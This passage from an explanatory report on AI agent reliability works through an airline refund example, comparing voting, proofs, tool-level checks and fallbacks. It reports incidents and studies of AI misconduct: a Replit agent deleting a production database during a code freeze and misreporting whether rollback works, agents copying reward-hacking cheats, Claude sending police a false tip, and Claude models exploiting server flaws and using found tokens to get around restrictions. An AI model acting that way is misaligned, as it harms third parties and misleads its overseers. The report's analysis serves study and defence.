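An action log records which tools the agent called, with what values, and what they returned. The harness writes the log, so it doesn't depend on the model describing itself accurately. Rabanser and colleagues used full logs of this kind to count broken rules. A log shows that the agent paid €480 and which fare rule it had looked up, but not whether that rule determined the amount.

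Published documentation covers the model in general, including its training data, known limits and effects in use. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM, 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average was 41, down 17 points in a year. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. The Stanford team had made several indicators stricter, which explains some of the fall. But only 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before. Six of the 13, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture.

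These scores are a year old, and the models tested have since been replaced. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) finds that 13 organisations have made uneven progress in documenting their models' effects, and that providers increasingly share this information privately. Better documentation would help the airline choose a supplier, but the airline couldn't use it to tell which of today's refunds is wrong.

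### When to pass a case to a person

The airline needs a warning of possible errors before it pays a refund. The agent's stated confidence can provide one if it separates correct decisions from wrong ones well, which the airline has to test on its own refunds. If it doesn't, the harness can run the decision twice and refer the refund to staff when the two results differ, as in the *Nature* experiment. This catches unstable decisions but misses a mistake that the agent makes every time. The harness can also compare each proposed payment with the booking data, which catches some errors regardless of the agent's stated confidence.

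Written reasoning is worth checking for signs of trouble, such as a remark that a document is missing, but the absence of such signs isn't enough reason to accept an answer. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) finds that answers that don't follow from the written reasoning tend to be uncertain but aren't consistently wrong.

Whichever signal the airline uses, staff should also check a random sample of the refunds that went through without review. Only these checks can find mistakes made with high confidence, and they also provide the recent cases needed to reset the threshold after fares, passengers or the model change.

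## What experiments with engineering measures show

Staff who check a random sample of refunds find most mistakes after the money has been paid. Engineers in other fields have long built dependable systems from parts that sometimes fail. They run several copies of a part, surround it with checks, or prove mathematically that it cannot fail in a particular way. Researchers have tried most of these measures with language models.

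### Voting among several runs

Suppose the airline's harness asks the agent for its refund decision three times, before any money moves, and follows the majority. If the decision is simply to pay or refuse, the vote goes wrong when at least two of the runs err. If each errs with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of this is

$$P_{\text{vote}} = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

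The first term covers the three ways exactly two runs can err, and the second covers the case where all three err. At $p = 0.1$, the vote fails 2.8% of the time, so voting removes nearly three quarters of the errors.

Now suppose that half of each run's error rate comes from a shared cause, such as a badly worded fare rule that misleads every run. With probability $c = 0.05$ the cause is present and all three runs err. Otherwise each errs independently with probability $q$. A total error rate of 10% requires $c + (1-c)q = 0.1$, so $q$ is about 0.053, and

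$$P_{\text{vote}} = c + (1-c)(3q^2 - 2q^3) \approx 0.058$$

Extra runs barely reduce the failure rate because some errors share a cause. Five runs would bring it down to 0.9% if all errors were independent, but the shared cause keeps it at 5.1%, and no number of runs can bring it below 5%.

Voting therefore helps most when an agent's errors are random. Of the two booking agents with 90% accuracy described earlier, the one that might fail on any request improves to 97.2% with three votes, while the one that always fails on the same tenth of requests stays at 90%. Voting can also increase errors. If an agent gets one kind of refund wrong 60% of the time, a majority vote of three gets it wrong 65% of the time.

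### Separately written programs

Software engineers had hoped to avoid shared causes of failure through N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program, then all the versions are run and the majority result is used. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

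Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests, then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

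Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and six of those never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. Others forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that programmers working separately make the same mistakes there.

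Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. Butler and Finelli report that other experiments confirmed the result, and they also show how testing can miss the problem. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure, yet the system would fail about 300 times as often as it would if the versions failed independently.

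Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They combined 23 models with several harnesses and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with an expected 115. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake, computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the language or the agent often made no difference.

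Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Ron and colleagues call this strong evidence that the method is useful, but much of the gain appears to have come from outvoting one bad program, which a longer acceptance test would probably have excluded. That program failed 10,469 times, more than all the others combined, and without it the average for a single program would have been about 173.

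A broader experiment gave a more modest result. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models solve 224 programming problems. Voting among five solutions raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain expected if the solutions had failed independently. When all the solutions came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the expected gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt style.

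### Different models, same wrong answers

Models from different companies also tend to give the same wrong answers to ordinary questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice would give 33%. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. This also affects automatic marking, because a judge model that shares another model's mistake marks it as correct.

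The models in that study are now old, but a recent benchmark supports the same conclusion. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Part of that gap must come from giving weak and strong models' votes equal weight.

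However, all 15 were wrong on only 1.6% of questions. The airline could therefore look for disagreement among several models, not just between two runs of one. If it sent every split decision to staff, far fewer mistakes would get through than under majority rule, but staff would have more work. Knight and Leveson describe two older systems of this type. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the flaps and slats, and the system disconnected if their results differed too much for too long. On the railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red when two programs disagreed.

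### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the most striking success for voting. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves. A model that got one move in 1,000 wrong would have practically no chance of finishing without an error.

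The method has three parts. First, each call to the model produces one move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the new position, and the harness passes these to the next call. The prompt leaves out the long history of earlier moves, which might confuse the model.

Second, the harness repeats each call until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other. Suppose there is only one plausible wrong answer, and let $p$ now be the chance that a vote is right. Every sequence of votes that ends with the right answer $k$ ahead has a mirror image that ends with the wrong answer $k$ ahead. The first contains $k$ more right votes than wrong ones, so it is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely. The chance of settling on the right answer is therefore

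$$P_{\text{step}} = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

and the chance of getting all $s$ steps right is $P_{\text{step}}^{\,s}$. If one vote in 1,000 is wrong, a lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance of completing the million moves without an error, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need few extra votes.

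Third, the harness discards any answer that is too long or has the wrong format, and runs the model again. Errors were far more common in long answers, and about one in ten answers beyond roughly 700 tokens was wrong. When software repaired badly formatted answers instead of discarding them, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves. This suggests that a formatting mistake is often a sign that the model's reasoning has gone wrong.

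With $k = 3$ and GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model even then, the system made every move correctly. Nearly all the moves took only a few rounds of voting, but one took 18 for no obvious reason.

The method works because each step is small and has exactly one right answer, so the harness can compare answers character by character. If each call had to produce $m$ moves, the chance of a fully correct answer would fall as $p^m$, and the expected cost would rise exponentially with $m$. The errors also have to be mostly independent, and in a trial on 10,000 positions, two separate runs never erred on the same one. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the experiment tested whether a model can carry out a plan, not whether it can find one.

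Parts of a refund fit this pattern, such as finding the fare class or counting the days until departure. But ordinary software can do most of these steps without voting, just as a short program can solve the Towers of Hanoi. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this about the puzzle, which they chose as a test of long tasks. The airline needs a language model for the parts that don't fit, such as deciding whether a passenger's account of a family illness meets the conditions for an exception. Three runs may all misread the same unclear rule, and a bigger lead in the vote would only make the mistake look more certain.

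### Cheating that spreads between agents

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several supposedly independent components fail at once for the same reason. In the experiments above, the shared cause existed before the runs began. A shared cause can also arise during a run if agents read one another's work.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which it could pass only by cheating. The instructions forbade cheating, and an honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault. Agents running alone on one of the main models cheated 7% of the time. Others worked in teams with a shared record of their teammates' submissions, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94%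 cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting cheats did not stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Vaid offers two explanations: the "accepted" label may act as permission, and the record also shows agents a method that works, which stays visible even if the label is removed.

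Results varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid warns that such rankings may depend on the setting, because another group found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The experimenters planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The study is therefore good evidence that cheating can spread, but it does not show how often cheating starts in a working system.

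Some remedies reduced cheating. In one experiment, a single cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest agent cut this to 12, and a second cut it to two. Handing the work to a new agent also helped. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% among agents that had never seen a cheat.

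Nobody has run this experiment with refunds. If the airline's agents consult past cases, one improper refund marked "approved" might become a precedent for all of them, and a vote among them would then confirm the mistake. As an inexpensive precaution, agents that vote should not see each other's answers, and staff who reverse a refund should both mark it as wrong and remove it from the shared case notes.

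### Restricting the form of the output

Other measures leave the model's errors alone and limit what they can do. The mildest is to restrict the output to a grammar, which is a set of rules for what counts as well-formed text. Before each draw, the software works out which tokens could continue a valid output, sets the probability of all others to zero, and rescales the rest. If $A_t$ is the set of tokens allowed at step $t$, the new probability of an allowed token $v$ is

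$$P'(v) = \frac{P(v)}{\sum_{u \in A_t} P(u)}$$

Output that isn't cut off early will always have the right format, so the refund tool will never receive a booking number with a letter missing or an amount written in words. But the grammar constrains only the format, so the tool could still receive an instruction to pay €250 to a passenger who is owed €25.

Using a grammar to enforce the refund limit, by allowing only amounts up to €300, can turn a forbidden payment into a wrong one. Suppose the model writes numbers one digit at a time and is about to ask for €480. After "48" the grammar rules out another digit, so the agent pays €48 and staff never hear about the case. The grammar would at least need to let the agent choose "hand to staff" before it starts writing an amount. Forcing the format may also hide a useful warning, if badly formatted answers are a sign of confusion in refunds as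 they were in the Towers of Hanoi.

### Checks that run before an action takes effect

The more dependable place for the limit is in ordinary software between the agent and the payment system. The model asks for a refund, and the refund tool decides whether to carry it out. Let $a$ be the requested amount, $r$ the total already refunded on the booking without staff approval, and $L$ the limit at that moment. The tool pays without approval only if

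$$r + a \le L$$

and otherwise sends the request to staff. Including $r$ prevents the agent from paying €480 as two refunds of €240. The tool should read $L$ from the airline's settings at each payment, so that a new limit applies at once to conversations already under way. Staff approval has to come from a staff login, because an agent could fill in a field labelled "approved by" itself.

This check works however the model behaves, which is a great advantage over prompts, training and voting. But it covers only actions that pass through it, so an agent may be able to give away the same value by issuing travel vouchers through another tool. It can also enforce only rules that a program can evaluate from the data it has. A program can compare €480 with €300, but it can't easily tell whether a hospital letter justifies an exception.

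### Simple fallbacks and reversible actions

A check that blocks an action has to leave the system in an acceptable state. Control engineers have a design for this called Simplex, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Most of the time, a complex controller runs the system. It performs well, but nobody can fully verify it. A monitor switches control to a simple, trusted controller before the system reaches a state from which the simple controller could not recover. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight controller used the control laws of the older 747.

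In the airline's case, the agent is the complex controller. The simple one could be a short program that refunds the full fare when the airline has cancelled a flight, and passes every other case to staff. The timing of the switch matters as much as the fallback, because the simple program cannot restore a seat that the agent has already given up. The monitor should require a confirmed hold on the new seat before it lets the agent cancel the old one.

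A fallback also has to be available and safe. Turning a railway signal red is a good fallback because a stopped train is usually safe. Sending refund requests to staff is fairly safe on a quiet day. After a snowstorm, staff might get thousands of requests at once, and a passenger stranded overnight could wait hours for money to pay for a hotel. The airline needs to test the fallback at that load.

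Mistakes also do less harm if the airline can undo them. One classic design, the recovery block, saves the state of the system, runs a program and tests the result. If the test fails, it restores the saved state and tries another program. An airline can similarly hold each refund for an hour before releasing the money. If the agent gets 3.5 refunds in 1,000 wrong and a check during that hour catches 80% of them, only 0.7 in 1,000 become losses. The delay is useful only with such a check, which has to use information the agent didn't use, such as the payment record, or it may repeat the agent's mistake. Some actions can't be reversed, such as telling a passenger that €480 is on its way or releasing a seat that somebody else then buys.

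### Machine-checked proof

Formal verification can cover every possible input to a program, not only those that somebody tests. Engineers state a property of the program in mathematical language and write a proof in which a small program, the proof checker, can verify every step. Writing such proofs used to be too slow for most software. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an earlier stage, when Claude could complete many difficult proof steps but still needed an expert to direct it.

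In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The libraries came from Google's OSS-Fuzz, a service that looks for bugs by running programs on enormous numbers of generated inputs (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). Each test program in OSS-Fuzz runs part of a library on whatever input it receives. The project turned these tests into statements about every possible input, and Claude then had to prove them.

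According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 of these test programs finish normally on inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs describe a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, so they hold for a real machine only as far as it behaves like the model. They don't cover library functions that the test programs never call.

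Even so, this is a large advance. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines, or 600,000 for a typical program of 18,000 machine instructions. While writing them, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed.

Freedom from crashes is a convenient property because it means the same thing for every program, but it is a weak one, since a program that paid every refund twice might never crash. Showing that a program does the right thing requires a specification of what that is. Sometimes one already exists, such as the published standard for the zlib compressed data format. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows that standard. In a separate project, Theorem's *lf-lean*, AI models translated 1,276 statements from a textbook on formal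 proof and verified 97% of the translations without help. The software could generate the correctness conditions automatically, because a translation is right if it matches the original. An airline's fare rules are written for human readers and come with no such specification, so somebody has to write a correct one.

### Verified code from an unreliable generator

A proof about a program holds no matter who or what wrote the program. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that proof writing suits language models because the checker rejects any proof with an invented step, and the model can then try again. A model that fails 99 times and succeeds on the hundredth attempt still delivers a valid proof. The model's reliability affects how many attempts it needs and whether it finds a proof at all, but not whether an accepted proof is correct.

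The 123 libraries therefore provide very little evidence about how reliable Claude is. Proving that a generator is reliable requires showing that its chance of failure, $f(x)$, stays below some bound for every request $x$. That requires a mathematical description of all the requests people might type and of what counts as a good answer to each. It also requires reasoning about a network with billions of parameters that nobody designed to be easy to analyse. Nobody knows how to do this for open-ended conversation.

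The airline's agent makes a separate decision for each passenger instead of producing a fixed program, so the airline can't verify its output once and then rely on it. But the airline could require the agent to justify each decision in a form that a small program can check. For example, to pay a refund, the agent might have to name the fare rule and the booking entries that satisfy it, and the refund tool would confirm that they match. The tool would still approve a refund under the wrong rule if the booking entries happened to satisfy that rule.

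### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Some researchers want to apply proof to AI systems much more widely. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. The guarantee may be probabilistic, for example that harm occurs less than once in a million uses.

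Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) objects that proofs are about symbols, while the harms people fear happen in the physical world. Proving that an AI system will never help cause an epidemic would require detailed data on present conditions and a far more accurate model of human biology and behaviour than any that exists. Even a correct proof would not guarantee safety if that model were wrong.

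The proposal accepts that a guarantee is only as good as its world model. It argues that the model can be cautious instead of exact, allowing for a wider range of outcomes than will really occur, and that it need only cover the setting in which the system works. This is a good argument for narrow systems but a less convincing one for a general assistant, because a model cautious enough to cover everything the assistant might affect could rule out almost every action. The proofs of October 2026 weaken a different objection, that verification takes too much expert labour. They do not address Dickson's main point, because the "world" in those proofs is a processor whose behaviour engineers have already specified.

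### Which measures enforce the refund limit

The refund limit is unusually easy to prove because the proof only has to model the airline's own payment ledger, and the specification is short: the system makes a payment only if $r + a \le L$ at that moment or a member of staff has approved it. The wording matters because a similar rule, that total unapproved refunds on a booking never exceed the limit, would become false as soon as the airline lowered the limit from €300 to €200 on a booking with €250 already refunded.

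The airline might not have to write the whole check itself. Amazon's cloud business has a policy engine called Cedar, which decides whether a user may perform a given action. *AI is rewriting the world's software. Who checks the math?* lists Cedar among formally verified systems already in production. A verified engine applies the policy exactly as written, so the airline would still have to make sure it had written the policy it wanted.

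| Measure | Unapproved payment of €480 | Wrong payment of €250 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of three runs | Stops it unless two runs err | Stops it unless two runs err |
| Grammar that caps the amount | Stops it as one payment, but not as two | No effect |
| Check in the refund tool | Stops it on every route that uses the tool | No effect |
| Hold of one hour before payment | Stops it if somebody checks in time | Stops it if somebody checks in time |
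| Proof that the tool's check is correct | Rules out bugs in the check | No effect |

A single breach of the airline's third requirement counts as a failure, so the airline needs the check in the refund tool. A proof would add assurance that the check works for every combination of amounts, including when two requests arrive at the same instant, a common source of bugs in payment software. For the wrong payment of €250, the airline has to rely on measures that only lower the error rate, and it must test them on its own refunds to find out by how much.

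## What incidents, service records and surveys show

A check in the refund tool stops only the failures that the airline anticipated. Accounts of incidents are valuable mainly because they include failures that nobody anticipated. But they are incomplete, because somebody has to notice the failure and the company involved usually decides how much to publish.

### The agent that deleted a production database

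In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building a web app on Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes and runs the code. Lemkin had been working with the agent for nine days when it deleted the app's database of executive contacts, according to an article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The deletion happened during a code freeze, when the agent was not supposed to change anything.

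The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, a return to an earlier saved state, would not work. It did work, as Lemkin wrote in a later post that LatestLY reproduces. The Stack quotes what appears to be Replit's documentation, which lists database changes among those a rollback undoes. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while the article in the Spanish post credits Replit.

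The main failure was in controlling the agent. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could still write to the production database, which held the app's live data. The danger was well known. Lemkin recalled that a chief technology officer's first rule was never to touch the production database.

Transparency failed too, since a user who believed what the agent said about the rollback would have given up on recoverable data. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent's explanation that it "panicked instead of thinking", and reports that the agent rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100. Such statements are poor evidence of what caused the deletion, because a model asked why it did something will usually produce a plausible answer, and this agent had just been wrong about the rollback.

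Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones, improved its rollback system and started work on a planning mode in which the agent cannot change live code. Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and a post-mortem, according to NDTV.

Separate databases protect the data even if the agent ignores its instructions, much as a check in the refund tool does. But none of these changes would stop an agent from giving wrong advice about recovery. If the airline's agent cancels the wrong seat, staff should look in the booking system to see whether they can restore it, rather than ask the agent.

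### Three faults in the service behind a model

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how three faults in the systems that run Claude, not in the model itself, made some of its answers worse in August and early September 2025.

| Fault | Start | Effect | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Some short requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for very long inputs | Fix from 4 September |
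| Corrupted output | 25 August | Some servers gave high probabilities to tokens that should be rare, such as Thai characters in an English reply | Reversed on 2 September |
| Token selection | 26 August | A fast method of finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results | Reversed on 4 September for one model and 12 September for another |

The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work between servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got a long run of poor answers while others noticed nothing. The share of requests affected also depended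 on where customers bought access to the model. It peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

These percentages count requests exposed to a fault, not wrong answers. Many misrouted requests presumably still got good replies, so we can't derive a probability of failure on demand from the percentages.

The token-selection fault goes back further, to December 2024, when engineers found that on one type of chip the software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. They added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a different bug. That bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Avižienis and colleagues would call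 this an elusive fault.

Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month. Its benchmarks did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to the servers.

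Anthropic then switched to an exact but slightly less efficient method of selecting tokens. It added a test for unexpected characters, developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run quality checks continuously on the live service. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a new wave of complaints about the quality of Claude Code, cancelled subscriptions and another post-mortem. A senior AI executive at the chip maker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

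### Watching for decline after release

Before the 2025 faults, Anthropic already ran benchmarks, made spot checks and released changes to small "canary" groups of users first. But a benchmark can miss a fault of this size. If a model gets 80% of questions right and a new fault ruins 0.8% of its answers at random, its score falls by 0.64 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing this drop from luck at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need about 61,000 questions before the change and another 61,000 after it.

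Testing for a specific symptom is much more sensitive. If 0.8% of English replies contained stray Thai characters, a program that searched for them would almost certainly find some among 1,000 replies. But engineers can write such a test only once they know the symptom, so providers also depend on complaints. Anthropic asks users to report bad answers through a command in Claude Code or a "thumbs down" button.

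The airline can watch for a decline in its service by checking a random sample of conversations every week. Suppose staff check 400 and raise an alarm if they find five or more failures. At the agent's usual failure rate of 0.35%, they would get a false alarm about once in 70 weeks. If the rate rose to 2.6%, they would have a 98% chance of noticing in the first week. If it only doubled, to 0.7%, the chance would be about 15% each week, so the alarm would take six or seven weeks on average.

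A snowstorm would set off the same alarm without any fault in the agent, because it brings harder requests. The airline can tell a storm from a fault by replaying a fixed set of old requests on a test copy every night. If results get worse on the weekly sample but stay steady on the fixed set, the requests have probably changed. If both get worse, engineers should suspect the model, the harness or the supplier's servers. The test copy must use the same supplier and the same route to the model as the live agent, or it could miss a fault like the routing one.

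Suppliers' public status pages are a poor way to learn that a model's output has got worse. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the status-page entry for the 2025 faults, listed Claude Opus 3 as affected on 12 September, so a customer who relied on it would have used a degraded model for the 17 days since the change responsible. Anthropic closed the entry on 17 September with a link to the post-mortem. Most status pages mainly record whether a service is available, and a service can count as available while giving wrong answers, such as an incorrect refund amount.

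### The false tip to Philadelphia police

At about 11:30 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a real unsolved homicide. Anthropic had told it, as part of an automated test, to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about the killing and had a form for witnesses. Claude wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page did not describe the killer.

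Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions. They barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things or making destructive submissions, but not from filling in and sending forms. So it is debatable whether Claude broke a rule. Sending the tip was still a failure by the definition of Avižienis and colleagues, which is based on a system's purpose rather than its written specification. The airline could make the same mistake by forbidding refunds above €300 and forgetting about travel vouchers. Listing the actions an agent may take, and having the harness block all others, is safer than listing the forbidden ones.

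Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with others that it sorts into four groups. Claude models had exploited basic software flaws to run commands on servers, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, bypassed tokens or fees that protected data, and used link-shortening services to evade a limit in their own web tool. Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

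Park's *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026) is a detailed Korean summary of four unintended behaviors that Anthropic disclosed from evaluations of its Claude models. In one, Claude Mythos Preview needed a public tool on a university's server for a scientific analysis, but the tool returned an error. The model extracted the tool's code through a script on the server and then used a flaw in the software to run the calculation there. In another, Claude Mythos 5 found an access token in the settings file of a local government's map site and used it to request the data directly.

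Nobody was attacking Claude in these cases, and the tasks were harmless. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that the model works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't finish a task as given. This is a failure of control for Anthropic, but closer to a security breach for the university, because software was running commands on its server without permission.

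The danger of giving models access to the live internet was not entirely new. Park explains that developers normally run public web-search benchmarks on the real internet because it is hard to imitate and they want results they can compare with those of other models. Anthropic also knew that training can reward a model for finding loopholes, and that the model may then look for them elsewhere.

### Why the tip took 72 days to find

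The false tip to the police was in Anthropic's logs from the start, but Anthropic found it only on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the event. The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Nobody had forwarded it to them. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

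The order in which Anthropic searched its logs helps explain the delay. It began in July with cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet access, then searched tests that were deliberately given access, and only later looked for less serious cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how large the search was. A scan that used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts found three serious incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those.

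The larger scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is encouraging but doesn't prove that it missed none. A scan that caught only half of such incidents would still have about a 6% chance of finding all four, and incidents already found by one search may be easier than average to find again. Dividing the four cases by 481 million also wouldn't give a valid failure rate, because the model probably couldn't reach the internet in most of those transcripts.

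The airline's log of tool calls would also be of little use if nobody read it. A short program could compare each payment with its booking overnight and send the mismatches to staff, who would then find most errors within a day.

Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably detects such behaviour. It is also changing its training. Park reports that Anthropic thinks stating the target, permitted actions and network boundary more clearly might have prevented some of the failures. But people give models vague tasks every day, so Anthropic also relies on other defences, including classifiers (programs that detect misbehaviour).

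### Failures without a count of uses

One incident is enough to disprove a claim that something can't happen, but it is very little evidence of how often it happens. One deleted database in 1,000 Replit projects would be alarming, and one in ten million might compare well with human programmers, but readers can't tell from the public accounts of Lemkin's case which rate is closer to the truth. Anthropic's 2025 post-mortem is unusual in giving the share of requests affected.

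The number of published incidents is an even worse guide to which supplier is most reliable, since it depends on who looks for failures and who publishes them. Anthropic announced failures it found by searching hundreds of millions of transcripts, but a competitor that never searched would have nothing to announce. Fortune notes that OpenAI also disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behaviour in September. Laws will not correct this uneven reporting soon, because US state rules on reporting incidents cover only critical safety incidents.

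Reports of individual incidents are also selective. Anthropic left out some details and the names of most of the organisations, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but the omissions prevent outsiders from checking whether the impact really was minimal. Outsiders could check in the Philadelphia case because the police had their own copy of the tip.

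### What practitioners and users report

Surveys can cover systems that never make the news. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), researchers interviewed 20 teams that had deployed agents and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had agents in deployment. In 68% of cases the agent took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the agent's work. The researchers conclude that practitioners achieve reliability more through the design of the whole system than through better algorithms.

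A limit on steps makes sense if errors build up. If an agent has an independent 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it completes ten steps without an error about 90% of the time and 100 steps about 37% of the time. A person who checks the work every ten steps can catch an error before the agent builds on it.

With only 86 respondents, a figure of 68% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points even in a random sample, and this sample wasn't random because practitioners chose whether to answer. The teams with agents in use also exclude those that gave up on an agent because it was unreliable. The survey is a year old, and models have improved so much since then that many teams may now allow longer runs. Because the survey records what teams do, it may include ten-step limits that teams keep out of habit after their agents no longer need them.

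In Anthropic's 2026 study of more than 80,000 people, the most common concern was unreliability, raised by just over a quarter of participants. Random error in a sample this large is only about 0.3 percentage points, but the sample wasn't random. The participants were Claude users who agreed to be interviewed by an AI system, so people who had stopped using Claude because of its mistakes were missing. Heavy AI users may also have been more likely to take part, and they see more errors because they ask more questions.

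The survey answers show what people worry about, which is different from how often the models fail. Concern could grow while models improve, if people give them more important work. A survey of the airline's passengers would show whether they trust the agent, but many who received €20 too little would never know that they were underpaid.

### Where incidents and benchmarks disagree

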